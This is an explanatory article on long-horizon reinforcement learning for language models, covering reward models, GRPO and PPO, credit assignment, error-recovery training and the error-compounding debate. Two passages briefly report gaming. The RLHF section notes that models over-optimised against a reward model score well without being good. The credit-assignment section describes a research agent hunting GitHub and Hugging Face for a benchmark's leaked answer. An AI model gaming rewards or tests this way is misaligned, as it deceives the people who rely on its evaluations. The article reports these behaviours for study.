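# Long-horizon reinforcement learning for language models: error recovery, edge cases and the limits of coherence

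## From rating single answers to training on whole tasks

Long-horizon reinforcement learning trains a language model on whole tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a software bug. The model acts, sees the result and acts again, and the reward depends on how the whole attempt went. Before this, developers mostly used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to improve one reply at a time. In Dwarkesh Patel's May 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who then led OpenAI's post-training work, described what he expected from training on longer tasks.

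### How a chat model comes about

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Schulman told Patel that the resulting model can generate text resembling random web pages and assign a probability to any continuation.

This base model does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model might continue it by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a good guess about what comes next on a web page. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, correctly named George W. Bush but then continued with governors, executive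 orders and facts about the calendar.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the format of a reply. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training with the same next-token objective, but score the model only on the answer tokens. The model learns to imitate the examples. This works well for teaching it to reply at all, but each example contains one acceptable answer and no information about which of two answers is better or what to avoid.

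Preference tuning supplies that comparison. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Schulman (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a purely pre-trained model, which they fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply.

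From these pairs the team trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The number has meaning only by comparison. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

so two replies with equal scores come out at 50 per cent, and a lead of one point corresponds to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the replies that people preferred tend to come out ahead.

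In the last step, the language model writes replies to 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. The reward model scores each reply, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A language model trained against the reward model for long enough will produce replies that score well without being good.

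The contractors preferred the largest tuned model's replies to GPT-3's in about 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Their ratings were a fairly noisy signal, since they agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

### One decision, then the end

Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment". The term comes from slot machines, where a player pulls one arm, collects any payout, and the round ends. Here, the model receives a prompt and replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. The reply may be hundreds of tokens long, but it is rewarded as a single action.

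Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference formally. They treat preference tuning as a degenerate decision problem, in which the number of steps $T$ equals 1 and every action leads straight to the end. Training then maximises the expected score of a single reply, $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$. For an agent that acts many times, the quantity to maximise becomes

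$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the model takes there, $R$ is the reward for it, and $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less. The sum is the less interesting part of the change. What matters more is that $s_t$ now depends on what the model did at earlier steps, so a bad action costs something later on.

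Developers do tune chat models on prompts containing several earlier turns, but according to *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), a paper on conversational training, the usual methods take those turns from the model as it was before tuning, not from the current model. If the current model tends to give a misleading answer in its second turn, it is never trained on the confused fifth turn that would follow. Schulman described a milder problem in the same interview. He told Patel that developers tend to train on one message at a time, and that raters see a short clarifying question as less complete than a long answer covering every possibility. He thought this might be part of why chatbots are so wordy. The benefit of the clarifying question comes a turn later, so the rating doesn't include it.

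### A coding agent that gets something wrong

Software repair illustrates the contrast. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) give their agent a description of a problem from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a sealed-off copy of the project. The agent can run ordinary shell commands, search and open files, replace lines of code, and submit its work, which ends the attempt.

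Suppose the description says that a program crashes when it opens an empty file. The agent searches for the function that reads files, opens it, and adds a check that returns an empty list. Then it runs the tests, and one fails because another part of the program relied on getting an error for an empty file. The agent opens that part, revises its first edit, and runs the tests again. They pass, and it submits. The standard terms map onto these eight actions as follows.

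| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The full situation at a given step, including what the agent cannot see | Every file, the source code and all running processes |
| Observation | What the agent actually sees | The problem description at first, then the output of each command |
| Action | What the agent does at one step | One command, possibly with some written reasoning before it |
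| Trajectory | The full record of one attempt | The description, all eight commands, their outputs and the final result |
| Horizon | The length of the task in steps or turns | Eight steps |
| Outcome reward | One score at the end of the attempt | 1 if the finished repair passes the validation tests, otherwise 0 |

Eight steps is short. Golubev and colleagues describe tasks of dozens of steps, with records that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. (Horizon in this sense differs from the "time horizon" of a model, which measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them.)

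This differs from preference tuning because the agent's own edit caused the failed test, and the agent then had to deal with the result. Error recovery means getting from there back to a path that can still succeed, and a model can practise it only if training continues after its mistakes. Training on software tasks doesn't have to work this way. Golubev and colleagues point out that SWE-RL, an earlier system for the same kind of work, had the model write the complete repair in one pass. A model trained that way might learn to write better repairs, but it would learn nothing directly about what to do after a failed test, because it never sees one.

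A drawback of the outcome reward is that it gives every action the same credit. In the example, all eight actions share the final 1, including the faulty edit. If the agent had submitted straight after that edit, all its actions would have shared a 0, including the sensible search. Working out which steps deserve the credit is called credit assignment, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that it gets harder as the horizon grows. Designers can also give smaller rewards for progress along the way, which the definition used by Zhang and colleagues allows. A single score at the end is still common, and *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses one for coding and other tool-using tasks.

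### Long thinking, long talking and long work

People use "long" or "multi-turn" training to mean three different things, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Long reasoning happens inside a single reply. The model writes out its thoughts, perhaps thousands of tokens, then gives an answer and receives a reward. It may notice and fix a slip in its own algebra, which is a kind of recovery, but nothing outside the model responds in the meantime. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore places this kind of training under the bandit setting. Much of the progress since 2024 began with such training. Lambert describes how developers replaced the reward model with automatic checks, for instance on mathematics problems, and scaled up the training. This changed the source of the reward but did not by itself change the number of decisions.

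In a long conversation, someone else does respond to what the model says. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposed having people compare entire conversations instead of single replies, and noted that the field had so far concentrated on single turns. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every participant in a negotiation, for up to five turns each, with a reward only at the end. The model therefore faced the results of what it had said earlier. But the reward came from another language model, which judged the conversation on criteria such as believability and whether a participant reached its goal. This is a less strict test than whether a program runs.

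A long task with tools adds an outside world that keeps its state, so a changed file stays changed. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* lists the consequences: effects that the agent cannot know in advance, delayed rewards, and actions that may be irreversible. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot undo that by reasoning harder. Schulman's example of what was coming was a model that carries out a whole coding project. That is a long task with tools, so evidence from tool-using tasks bears most directly on his prediction.

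The labels in research papers do little to distinguish these. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some papers use "multi-turn" for a single query that involves a tool. What we can learn from an experiment depends on whether the model's actions changed what it saw next, and on what the reward covered.

### What Schulman predicted

Metacast's podcast directory entry, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), dates the interview to 15 May 2024. Patel asked what models would be able to do in the coming years. Schulman said that within one or two years they could do much more involved work, such as taking high-level instructions for a coding project, writing the files, testing them, looking at the output and perhaps iterating. Patel then asked what would have to change, and the four claims come from the exchange that followed.

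Schulman's first claim was that training models to carry out long projects would make them a lot better at it. Most of the training data at the time, he said, was "more like doing single steps at a time", and because the area was new there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit". He named reinforcement learning as one way to do this, and said that scoring each step would help as well as scoring the final result. He thought longer tasks would need more capable models and that training on them would cost more.

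He also expected that as models improve, they get better at recovering from errors and handling edge cases, which are situations the training data covers rarely or not at all. This claim about models in general is easy to confuse with the one about training. An experiment in which long-task training teaches a model to recover supports only the claim about training. Testing the general claim requires comparing weaker and stronger models that had similar practice at recovering.

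The third claim was that recovery would take little extra data. A better model would be more sample efficient, meaning it would need fewer examples to learn something, so "just a little bit of data", or generalisation from its other abilities, would get it back on track. Patel did not see why generalisation and recovery should be connected, and Schulman conceded that they were "not directly connected". He then argued for an indirect link. A diverse dataset contains a little of everything, including a few cases of getting back on track, and a model that generalises well can apply those cases to a new situation. A weaker model could learn almost anything with enough data, but only with a lot of effort in each domain. None of the examples of generalisation he mentioned from OpenAI's own work involved recovery in the middle of a long task.

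Schulman's last claim concerned the limits of coherence, which here means keeping actions directed at the same goal over many steps, even if some of those steps are wrong. He told Patel that he did not think a small gain in coherence would be "all it takes to get to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do the range of cognitive work that a skilled person can do). He expected other deficits to remain but said he could not name the main ones exactly. His claim does not address what a large gain in coherence would do, and earlier in the conversation he had said that some improvement on long tasks "might go quite far".

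These are the predictions of a practitioner, who made them in conversation and hedged most of them. He was well placed to make them, but he presented no experiments on long tasks and gave no numbers that would settle what counts as "a lot better" or "a little bit of data". Developers have certainly taken up the kind of training he had in mind: Zhang and colleagues drew on more than 500 recent works for their survey, and Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, describes how the turn to coding agents changed the standard recipes. Popularity doesn't tell us whether the gains came easily, or whether they came for the reasons he gave. Put as questions that evidence could answer, his claims are these:

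1. Does training on whole tasks of many steps make language models much better at long projects, and how easily do the gains come?
2. Do more capable models recover from their own errors and handle edge cases better, apart from any special practice at doing so?
3. Does recovery need only a little extra data, and is generalisation from pre-training the reason?
4. If a model stays coherent for longer, how far does that take it towards general capability, and what is still missing?

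## How reinforcement learning over many steps works

Schulman expected training on long projects to bring easy gains, but whether it does depends on how the training works. The basic method used for single replies also applies to long projects almost unchanged, but problems arise as attempts get longer. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 tries to fix them.

### One training update

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example tries to fix the same bug eight times. The model draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. One searches the wrong file, and another submits without running the tests. Two attempts fix the bug, and the validation tests give those a 1 and the other six a 0. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens it wrote in the two successes become more likely in those situations, and the tokens from the six failures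 less likely. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The agents in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) made eight attempts per task, so groups of eight are realistic. A round of training usually combines many tasks, though. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks in every round, or 512 attempts in all.

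The direction in which the weights move is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model's way of choosing actions). In its simplest form it is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token that the model wrote in attempt $i$, and $h_{i,t}$ is everything that came before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives that token. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better attempt $i$ went than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the attempt, and a negative one lowers it.

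To calculate the advantage, one needs some idea of what to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheap answer called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two successes in eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the spread (the standard deviation) is 0.433.

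| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two successes | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the six failures | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages add up to zero, and each success counts three times as much as each failure. Their values depend on which version of the standard deviation a program uses, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the standard deviation formula gives +1.62 for a success and −0.54 for a failure. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

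Lambert notes that dividing by the spread gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, against 1.00 for a success in an evenly split group. Without the division, the figures would be 0.88 and 0.50. Tai and colleagues leave out the division because their rewards come from a language model acting as judge, whose scores vary slightly from one reading to the next. Under their formula, two attempts scored 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, and two attempts only 0.02 apart get +0.02 and −0.02. Dividing by the spread would turn both pairs into +1 and −1, so random variation in the judge's scores would count as much as a real difference.

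Most systems also limit how far one round can move the model. They divide each token's new probability by its old one and stop rewarding the change once the ratio leaves a set range, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. This method, called clipping, comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

### Tokens the model did not write

The record of an attempt contains both the commands and reasoning that the model wrote and the file contents, error messages and test results that the environment supplied. Training has to leave the environment's text out of the calculation. Otherwise, training on a successful attempt would make the model more likely to produce the error messages in it.

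*Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The program feeds the whole record through the model once, reads the probabilities at the positions the model wrote, and ignores the rest using a mask, a list of ones and zeros as long as the record. The environment's text still influences what follows, since the model reads it before choosing its next action. Without the mask, sudden large gradients destabilised training whenever the environment returned unexpected text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the rule as simple to state but easy to get wrong, and recommends building the mask piece by piece during the attempt.

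Supervised fine-tuning may be a better stage than reinforcement learning for learning from the environment's output. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared fine-tuning a terminal agent to imitate only the commands with fine-tuning it to also predict what the terminal would print, in both cases before reinforcement learning. The agent that imitated only commands became worse than its base model at predicting the terminal's output, and later gained less from reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that losing this ability may partly explain the smaller gain. This finding doesn't contradict the rule of masking the environment's output during reinforcement learning, because the extra prediction happened during supervised fine-tuning.

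### One score for hundreds of actions

Tai and colleagues show a training attempt in which their research agent made 75 tool calls to find out how many red life rings hang beside a hotel pool. The agent spent much of the attempt trying to identify people in a picture. It cropped an image at call 71 with the same settings it had used at call 17, and it repeatedly visited GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, to look for the benchmark's answer. Only the last two calls led to the right hotel, and the agent correctly answered that there were two rings.

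If that attempt scored above its group's average, a single shared advantage would reinforce the hunt for leaked answers as strongly as the search that found the hotel. Over enough attempts, such mistakes in credit tend to cancel out, since useless actions turn up in failures too. But longer attempts contain more of these mistakes, so the gradient gets noisier, and each attempt also takes more compute.

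A learned value function, or critic, can separate the actions. This is a second network that predicts the final reward from the record so far. Suppose it puts the coding agent's chance of success at 50 per cent before the faulty edit, at 30 per cent after the edit and the failed test, and at 80 per cent after the repair. The credit for a step is then the change in the prediction plus any reward received at that step:

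$$\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

The faulty edit gets −0.2 and the repair +0.5, although both belong to a successful attempt. PPO usually also counts later changes towards earlier actions, using $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This is a problem if the program applies the formula to every token. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, an event 100 tokens later counts at less than 1 per cent of its full weight for the current token, and a single command with its reasoning can easily be longer than 100 tokens.

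Counting in turns avoids this. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked at 2,048 attempts by a search agent and found that the critic's predictions changed mostly between turns. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variation within an attempt. Their method therefore passes credit back from turn to turn, and then adjusts it for the tokens within each turn:

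$$A_{t,i} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \beta\left(A_{t,i}^{\text{local}} - \text{mean}_i\,A_{t,i}^{\text{local}}\right)$$

The bracketed term averages to zero, so the adjustment redistributes credit among a turn's tokens without changing their average. The method also measures how far an update has moved the model by the change in probability of the whole turn instead of each token.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard search questions, an already tuned model with 4 billion parameters started at 8.8 per cent. GRPO raised its score to 39.3, PPO to 40.9, the best competing method to 43.8, and multiscale optimisation to 48.1, so most of the improvement came from using reinforcement learning at all. Adding a critic helped unevenly. PPO scored 11.7 per cent against GRPO's 4.3 on a set of automation tasks, but scored lower than GRPO on GAIA, a test of general assistant questions. When multiscale optimisation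 assigned credit only by turn ($\beta = 0$), it scored 41.8 on BrowseComp-Plus, barely above ordinary PPO, which suggests that turns are not enough as the unit of credit and that the method also needed the distinctions within them. Ren and colleagues ran each setting once and picked the best checkpoint from every run, which makes the smaller differences hard to trust.

A critic also takes memory and training time, and it assigns credit accurately only if its predictions are accurate. *VETTA* (2026) reduces both memory and training time by building the critic from just the early layers of the pre-trained model, with separate outputs for turns and tokens. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses no critic. Its method, GiGPO, searches the attempts at a task for moments when the environment was in exactly the same state. If the agent was in the same room of a simulated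 house in two attempts, and opened the fridge in one but left the room in the other, GiGPO can compare what followed. According to *State2State* (2026), the final advantage is the whole attempt's advantage plus a weighted step-level advantage.

GiGPO needs no extra attempts, and other teams that used it as a baseline found moderate gains. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GiGPO scored 78.9 per cent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, against 70.3 for GRPO, but did no better than GRPO on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. GiGPO's weakness is that states must repeat. In a large software project, two attempts may never produce exactly the same files, and GiGPO then becomes plain GRPO. The method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps both kinds of credit but varies their weights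 at each step according to how improbable the model's response was.

Process rewards address the problem by scoring intermediate steps. Schulman had said this would help. Tai and colleagues use a mild form, subtracting 0.10 from an attempt's reward for faults such as repeating a search. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) goes further. It breaks one reference solution per problem into intermediate points and rewards an attempt for how many it reaches. The paper reports learning on mathematics problems too hard for training on final answers alone. However, someone has to supply the reference solution, and a long project may have many good solutions that share few intermediate points.

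### Slow attempts, narrowing behaviour and full contexts

Better credit assignment doesn't help if the agent almost never succeeds. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model of long reasoning problems and shows that the number of attempts needed to train directly at full length grows exponentially with the horizon. Starting with short problems and lengthening them in stages avoids the exponential growth. The result is mathematical and assumes each step is either right or wrong, so it doesn't directly show what happens when an agent uses tools and can go back to fix mistakes.

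In preliminary experiments for *AgentGym-RL* (2025), agents that were allowed many turns from the start of training drifted into redundant reasoning and pointless actions, and training eventually collapsed. *AgentGym-RL* therefore used an interaction budget that grows on a fixed schedule. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of longer budgets levels off, and replaced the schedule with a rule that bases the limit on the 90th percentile of the lengths of the agent's successful attempts. If nine in ten successes take at most 18 turns, a budget of 60 mainly gives failing attempts more turns. On two tool-use benchmarks, this rule gave the best success rates and saved up to a quarter of the tokens per training step.

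Those savings matter because collecting attempts takes up so much of the training time. In the Long-MDR run, collecting one round took an average of 14.8 minutes, excluding updates, while the limit was 25 turns. After the limit changed, the average was 25.3 minutes and the peak was 36.2. At every point in the run, failed attempts used more tool calls on average than successful ones.

As training goes on, the model also tends to concentrate on a narrow set of actions. Researchers track this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Some fall in entropy is a normal part of learning. But if all attempts in a group become alike, they get the same reward and their advantages become zero. Tai and colleagues argue that the effect is worse over a long task, because one early choice can determine which sources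 the agent looks at. They use a bonus to raise entropy again.

Low entropy alone is weak evidence of trouble, though. In one of Ren and colleagues' runs, PPO's entropy dropped sharply while its scores kept improving. They recommend pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, as a more direct test of whether useful variety remains.

Finally, the record of a long attempt may outgrow the model's context, the amount of text it can read at once. One solution is to summarise the record. Jiang and colleagues describe MemAgent, a system that answers questions about long documents by reading them in chunks and rewriting a short memory after each one. It discards the earlier chunks and answers from the last memory. GRPO gives the final advantage to every token, including those in the memories, so the model learns what is worth writing down. Summarising frees space in the context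 but creates another credit problem, since a wrong answer may come from a detail dropped many chunks earlier. *KLong* (2026) splits long example trajectories into pieces for supervised fine-tuning, then extends the time limit in stages during reinforcement learning.

### Long-MDR: a recipe for 75 turns

Tai and colleagues' October 2026 paper combines several of these remedies. Their agent answers questions about images by searching the web, visiting pages and cropping pictures. It starts from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, which they first fine-tuned on about 27,000 example trajectories. They describe the work as the first reinforcement learning of this kind with a context of 128,000 tokens and more than 75 tool turns. The 75 is an upper limit, and the average attempt used 14.3 tool calls in the first five rounds and 21.7 in the last five.

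For the first five rounds, when learning would otherwise be slow, a larger model (Qwen3.8-27B) helps train the agent. The agent still makes its own attempts. When an attempt is not fully correct, the larger model assigns a probability to each token the agent wrote. Tokens that the larger model finds more likely than the agent did get a positive advantage, and the others get a negative one. The effect is stronger for attempts with lower rewards. This technique, called on-policy distillation, gives feedback on every token while the final score provides little information.

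The interaction budget grows from 25 turns to 50 after round 5 and to 75 after round 15. The third component responds to a collapse in variety. If entropy falls sharply while the reward has stopped improving, the program returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. In the main run, it went back to round 20.

The finished agent came first among agents of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five of six benchmarks and second on the other. On BrowseComp-V³, the hardest benchmark for most of these agents, it scored 35.7 per cent with 50 turns, against 32.3 for the next best agent of similar size. A validation score of 42.3 with 75 turns suggests that it could make use of the extra turns. But the other agents started from different models and used different training data. The comparison also leaves out the agent as it was before reinforcement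 learning, so it can't show how much the training recipe improved it.

That would be the job of the ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time, and here the evidence is thinner. Tai and colleagues present them mostly as learning curves, without a table of final scores:

- With distillation, the agent did better at both checkpoints of a ten-round comparison, but its validation score fell when distillation continued. The main run therefore stops it after five rounds.
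- With a fixed limit of 75 turns from the start, early validation scores were about the same as with 25 turns, and then declined.
- After the return to round 20, the resumed run reached higher validation scores than the original continuation.

The fixed-limit test suggests that a large budget brought no early benefit despite the extra compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. That run kept distillation on, and continued distillation also preceded a decline in the 25-turn comparison. Similarly, the rescue changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so either could have made the difference. The recipe worked as a whole, but how much each part contributed is still unknown.

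### Training an agent to recover

All these methods can make recovery more likely, because an agent that fixes its mistakes gets more reward, but none targets recovery specifically. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* notes that most evaluations still mainly measure final success, which can rise simply because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Two methods from October 2026 train recovery directly.

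In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first measured how often Qwen3-8B, an already tuned open model, recovers from its errors without special training. They used two tests of multi-turn tool use, BFCL-v3 and the customer service simulation τ²-bench. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the steps. About 84 per cent of attempts contained an error. Qwen3-8B later repaired 19 per cent of its faulty steps, and it repaired every error in only 14 per cent of the attempts that had any.

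ReflectPO gives the agent practice at these points. It compares attempts that began identically but ended with different rewards, and looks for loops in which an agent repeats itself. A stronger model writes a hint about what went wrong. The program restores a saved copy of the environment from after the mistake, and the agent continues from there with the hint. The advantage of the new actions depends on how much the final reward improved over the original attempt. Before the update, the program deletes the hint from the record, so the agent learns to make the correction without one.

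ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's score over both tests combined from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent. GRPO reached 39.9, Reinforce++ (the method ReflectPO builds on) 41.3, and GiGPO, the best baseline, 42.8. About half of the gain over Reinforce++ came from finer credit assignment and half from the recovery attempts. On the telecom part of τ²-bench, no method beat the starting model.

The recovery rates changed less than the scores. Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors but left the rates almost unchanged. ReflectPO repaired 2.5 percentage points more of the faulty steps than Reinforce++ did, and fully corrected 2.7 points more of the attempts with errors. Some of these repairs are impressive. In one example, the agent set a spending limit of 20,000 dollars when the user had meant yuan. The tool accepted the figure, but the agent later corrected it to 2,857.14 dollars. Although ReflectPO was designed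 for recovery, its improvement was small and from a low base, and the count relies on a language model's judgement of what an error is.

In ReTRAIL, a method from Ye and colleagues, the agent can return the environment to an earlier state, write a short note on what it learned from the abandoned path, and try again. Training adds two signals. One compares different continuations from the same state, much as GiGPO does, except that rewinding produces the repeated states on purpose. The other rewards the note by the progress made after rewinding minus the progress made on the abandoned path. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with several baselines, allowing every agent at most 60 calls per task at test time.

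| Success rate (%) | GRPO, no rewind | GRPO, rewind | GRPO, up to three tries | ReTRAIL, no rewind | ReTRAIL, rewind | ReTRAIL, up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 54.6 | 51.6 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 63.5 | 95.3 |
| Sokoban | 70.3 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 76.6 | 87.5 | 93.7 |
| ALFWorld | 91.3 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 48.9 | 47.5 | 52.1 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 71.2 |

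The agent trained with GRPO did slightly worse when it could rewind, so access alone didn't help. ReTRAIL's agent had learned when to rewind. Its 95.3 per cent on MineSweeper needs careful interpretation, because an agent that hits a mine can note the position and return to the same board with information that a first attempt lacks. The best baseline reached 70.8 per cent under the same rules, so the training clearly contributed, but the single-try results are a better measure of ordinary recovery. Without rewinding, ReTRAIL led the best baseline by less than one point in three environments and trailed GiGPO by 2.3 points on Sokoban.

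Most of what the agent learned therefore depends on being able to undo things. A programmer can restore an earlier version of some code but can't unsend a payment to a stranger, and Ye and colleagues warn against treating restored states as reversals of real-world consequences. ReflectPO produced much smaller gains, but its agent has to continue from its mistake without undoing it, which is closer to what Schulman meant by getting back on track.

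### What companies have disclosed

Companies publish some of this research. Li and Cai work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and Jiang and colleagues include Microsoft staff. Their experiments use open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and do not show how a commercial product is trained. DeepSeek published GRPO and, according to *OR Else*, later used group-relative training at a larger scale for its R1 model. That training was for long reasoning, not for work with tools.

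Less information is available about that kind of work. Tai and colleagues mention Rufus-Air, an open training recipe from 2026 that includes a search stage with up to 100 tool calls per attempt. Apple lists a 2025 workshop talk by Krähenbühl, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, but gives only the title and speaker. From sources like these, an outsider can't learn how long the attempts run, how much of the reward comes from intermediate steps, or how many attempts a leading laboratory needs when it trains its main model on long projects. The measured gains come from models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, mostly on tasks of a few dozen steps, and it is unclear how far those gains carry over to the largest models.

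## Theory: how errors add up over a long task and what recovery changes

ReflectPO made its agent only slightly better at repairing mistakes. How much such a gain helps depends on how long the task is and how an error affects the rest of the attempt.

### If every error is fatal

The simplest model gives the agent the same chance $p$ of getting each step right, treats the steps as independent, and lets any error ruin the attempt. The chance of completing $T$ steps is then

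$$P(\text{success}) = p^{T}$$

and the length at which this chance has fallen to a level $s$ is

$$T_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Once errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is, since a rise in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the score on a test of single steps. They offer the formula only as an illustration, because in their experiments accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones.

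Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer then at Meta, drew the opposite conclusion from the same formula. In his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he called language models that write one token after another "doomed". If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $T$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^T$, and he thought this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If $e$ is 1 per cent, an answer of 69 tokens, or about fifty words, has about an even chance of being correct.

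LeCun acknowledged in an interview that month, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that the argument relies on a strong assumption that errors are independent. Fridman asked whether a model might be pulled back towards the truth, since most of its training text is presumably true. LeCun said no, arguing that developers could fine-tune a model for the questions that most people ask, but not for the enormous number of unusual ones. Two months later, Schulman made nearly the opposite prediction about edge cases.

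The formula also assumes that every error is permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists this assumption with independence and a constant error rate, and notes that dropping any of the three can make the predicted decline much less steep. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice, and correct it, so the chance of error goes up and then down. The formal analysis in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still treats errors as permanent, because later tokens can never reduce its measure of the distance between the model's output and the correct one.

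One could defend LeCun's formula by counting only fatal errors, meaning those that no later text can correct. His slide shows the correct answers as a tree within a larger tree of all possible texts. If the smaller tree includes texts that contain a mistake and its correction, leaving that tree is permanent by definition. But $e$ is then the rate of fatal errors, which may be far lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes, and LeCun gives no estimate of it on the slide.

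*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attacks the constant rate instead. It divides an answer into $k$ key tokens, which carry most of the risk, and the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{other}})^{T-k}$$

If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the other tokens have a rate of 0.001 per cent, the answer is correct 81 per cent of the time. If every token had a 1 per cent error rate, it would be correct about 0.004 per cent of the time. The argument depends on key tokens making up a smaller share of the text as it gets longer. That seems plausible for prose but less so for an agent, because each new command may be another important choice.

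### Why imitation can make errors spread

An error is more likely to be fatal if the agent hasn't learned what to do after it. Imitation learning often produces such agents. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action in each situation. Supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories works this way.

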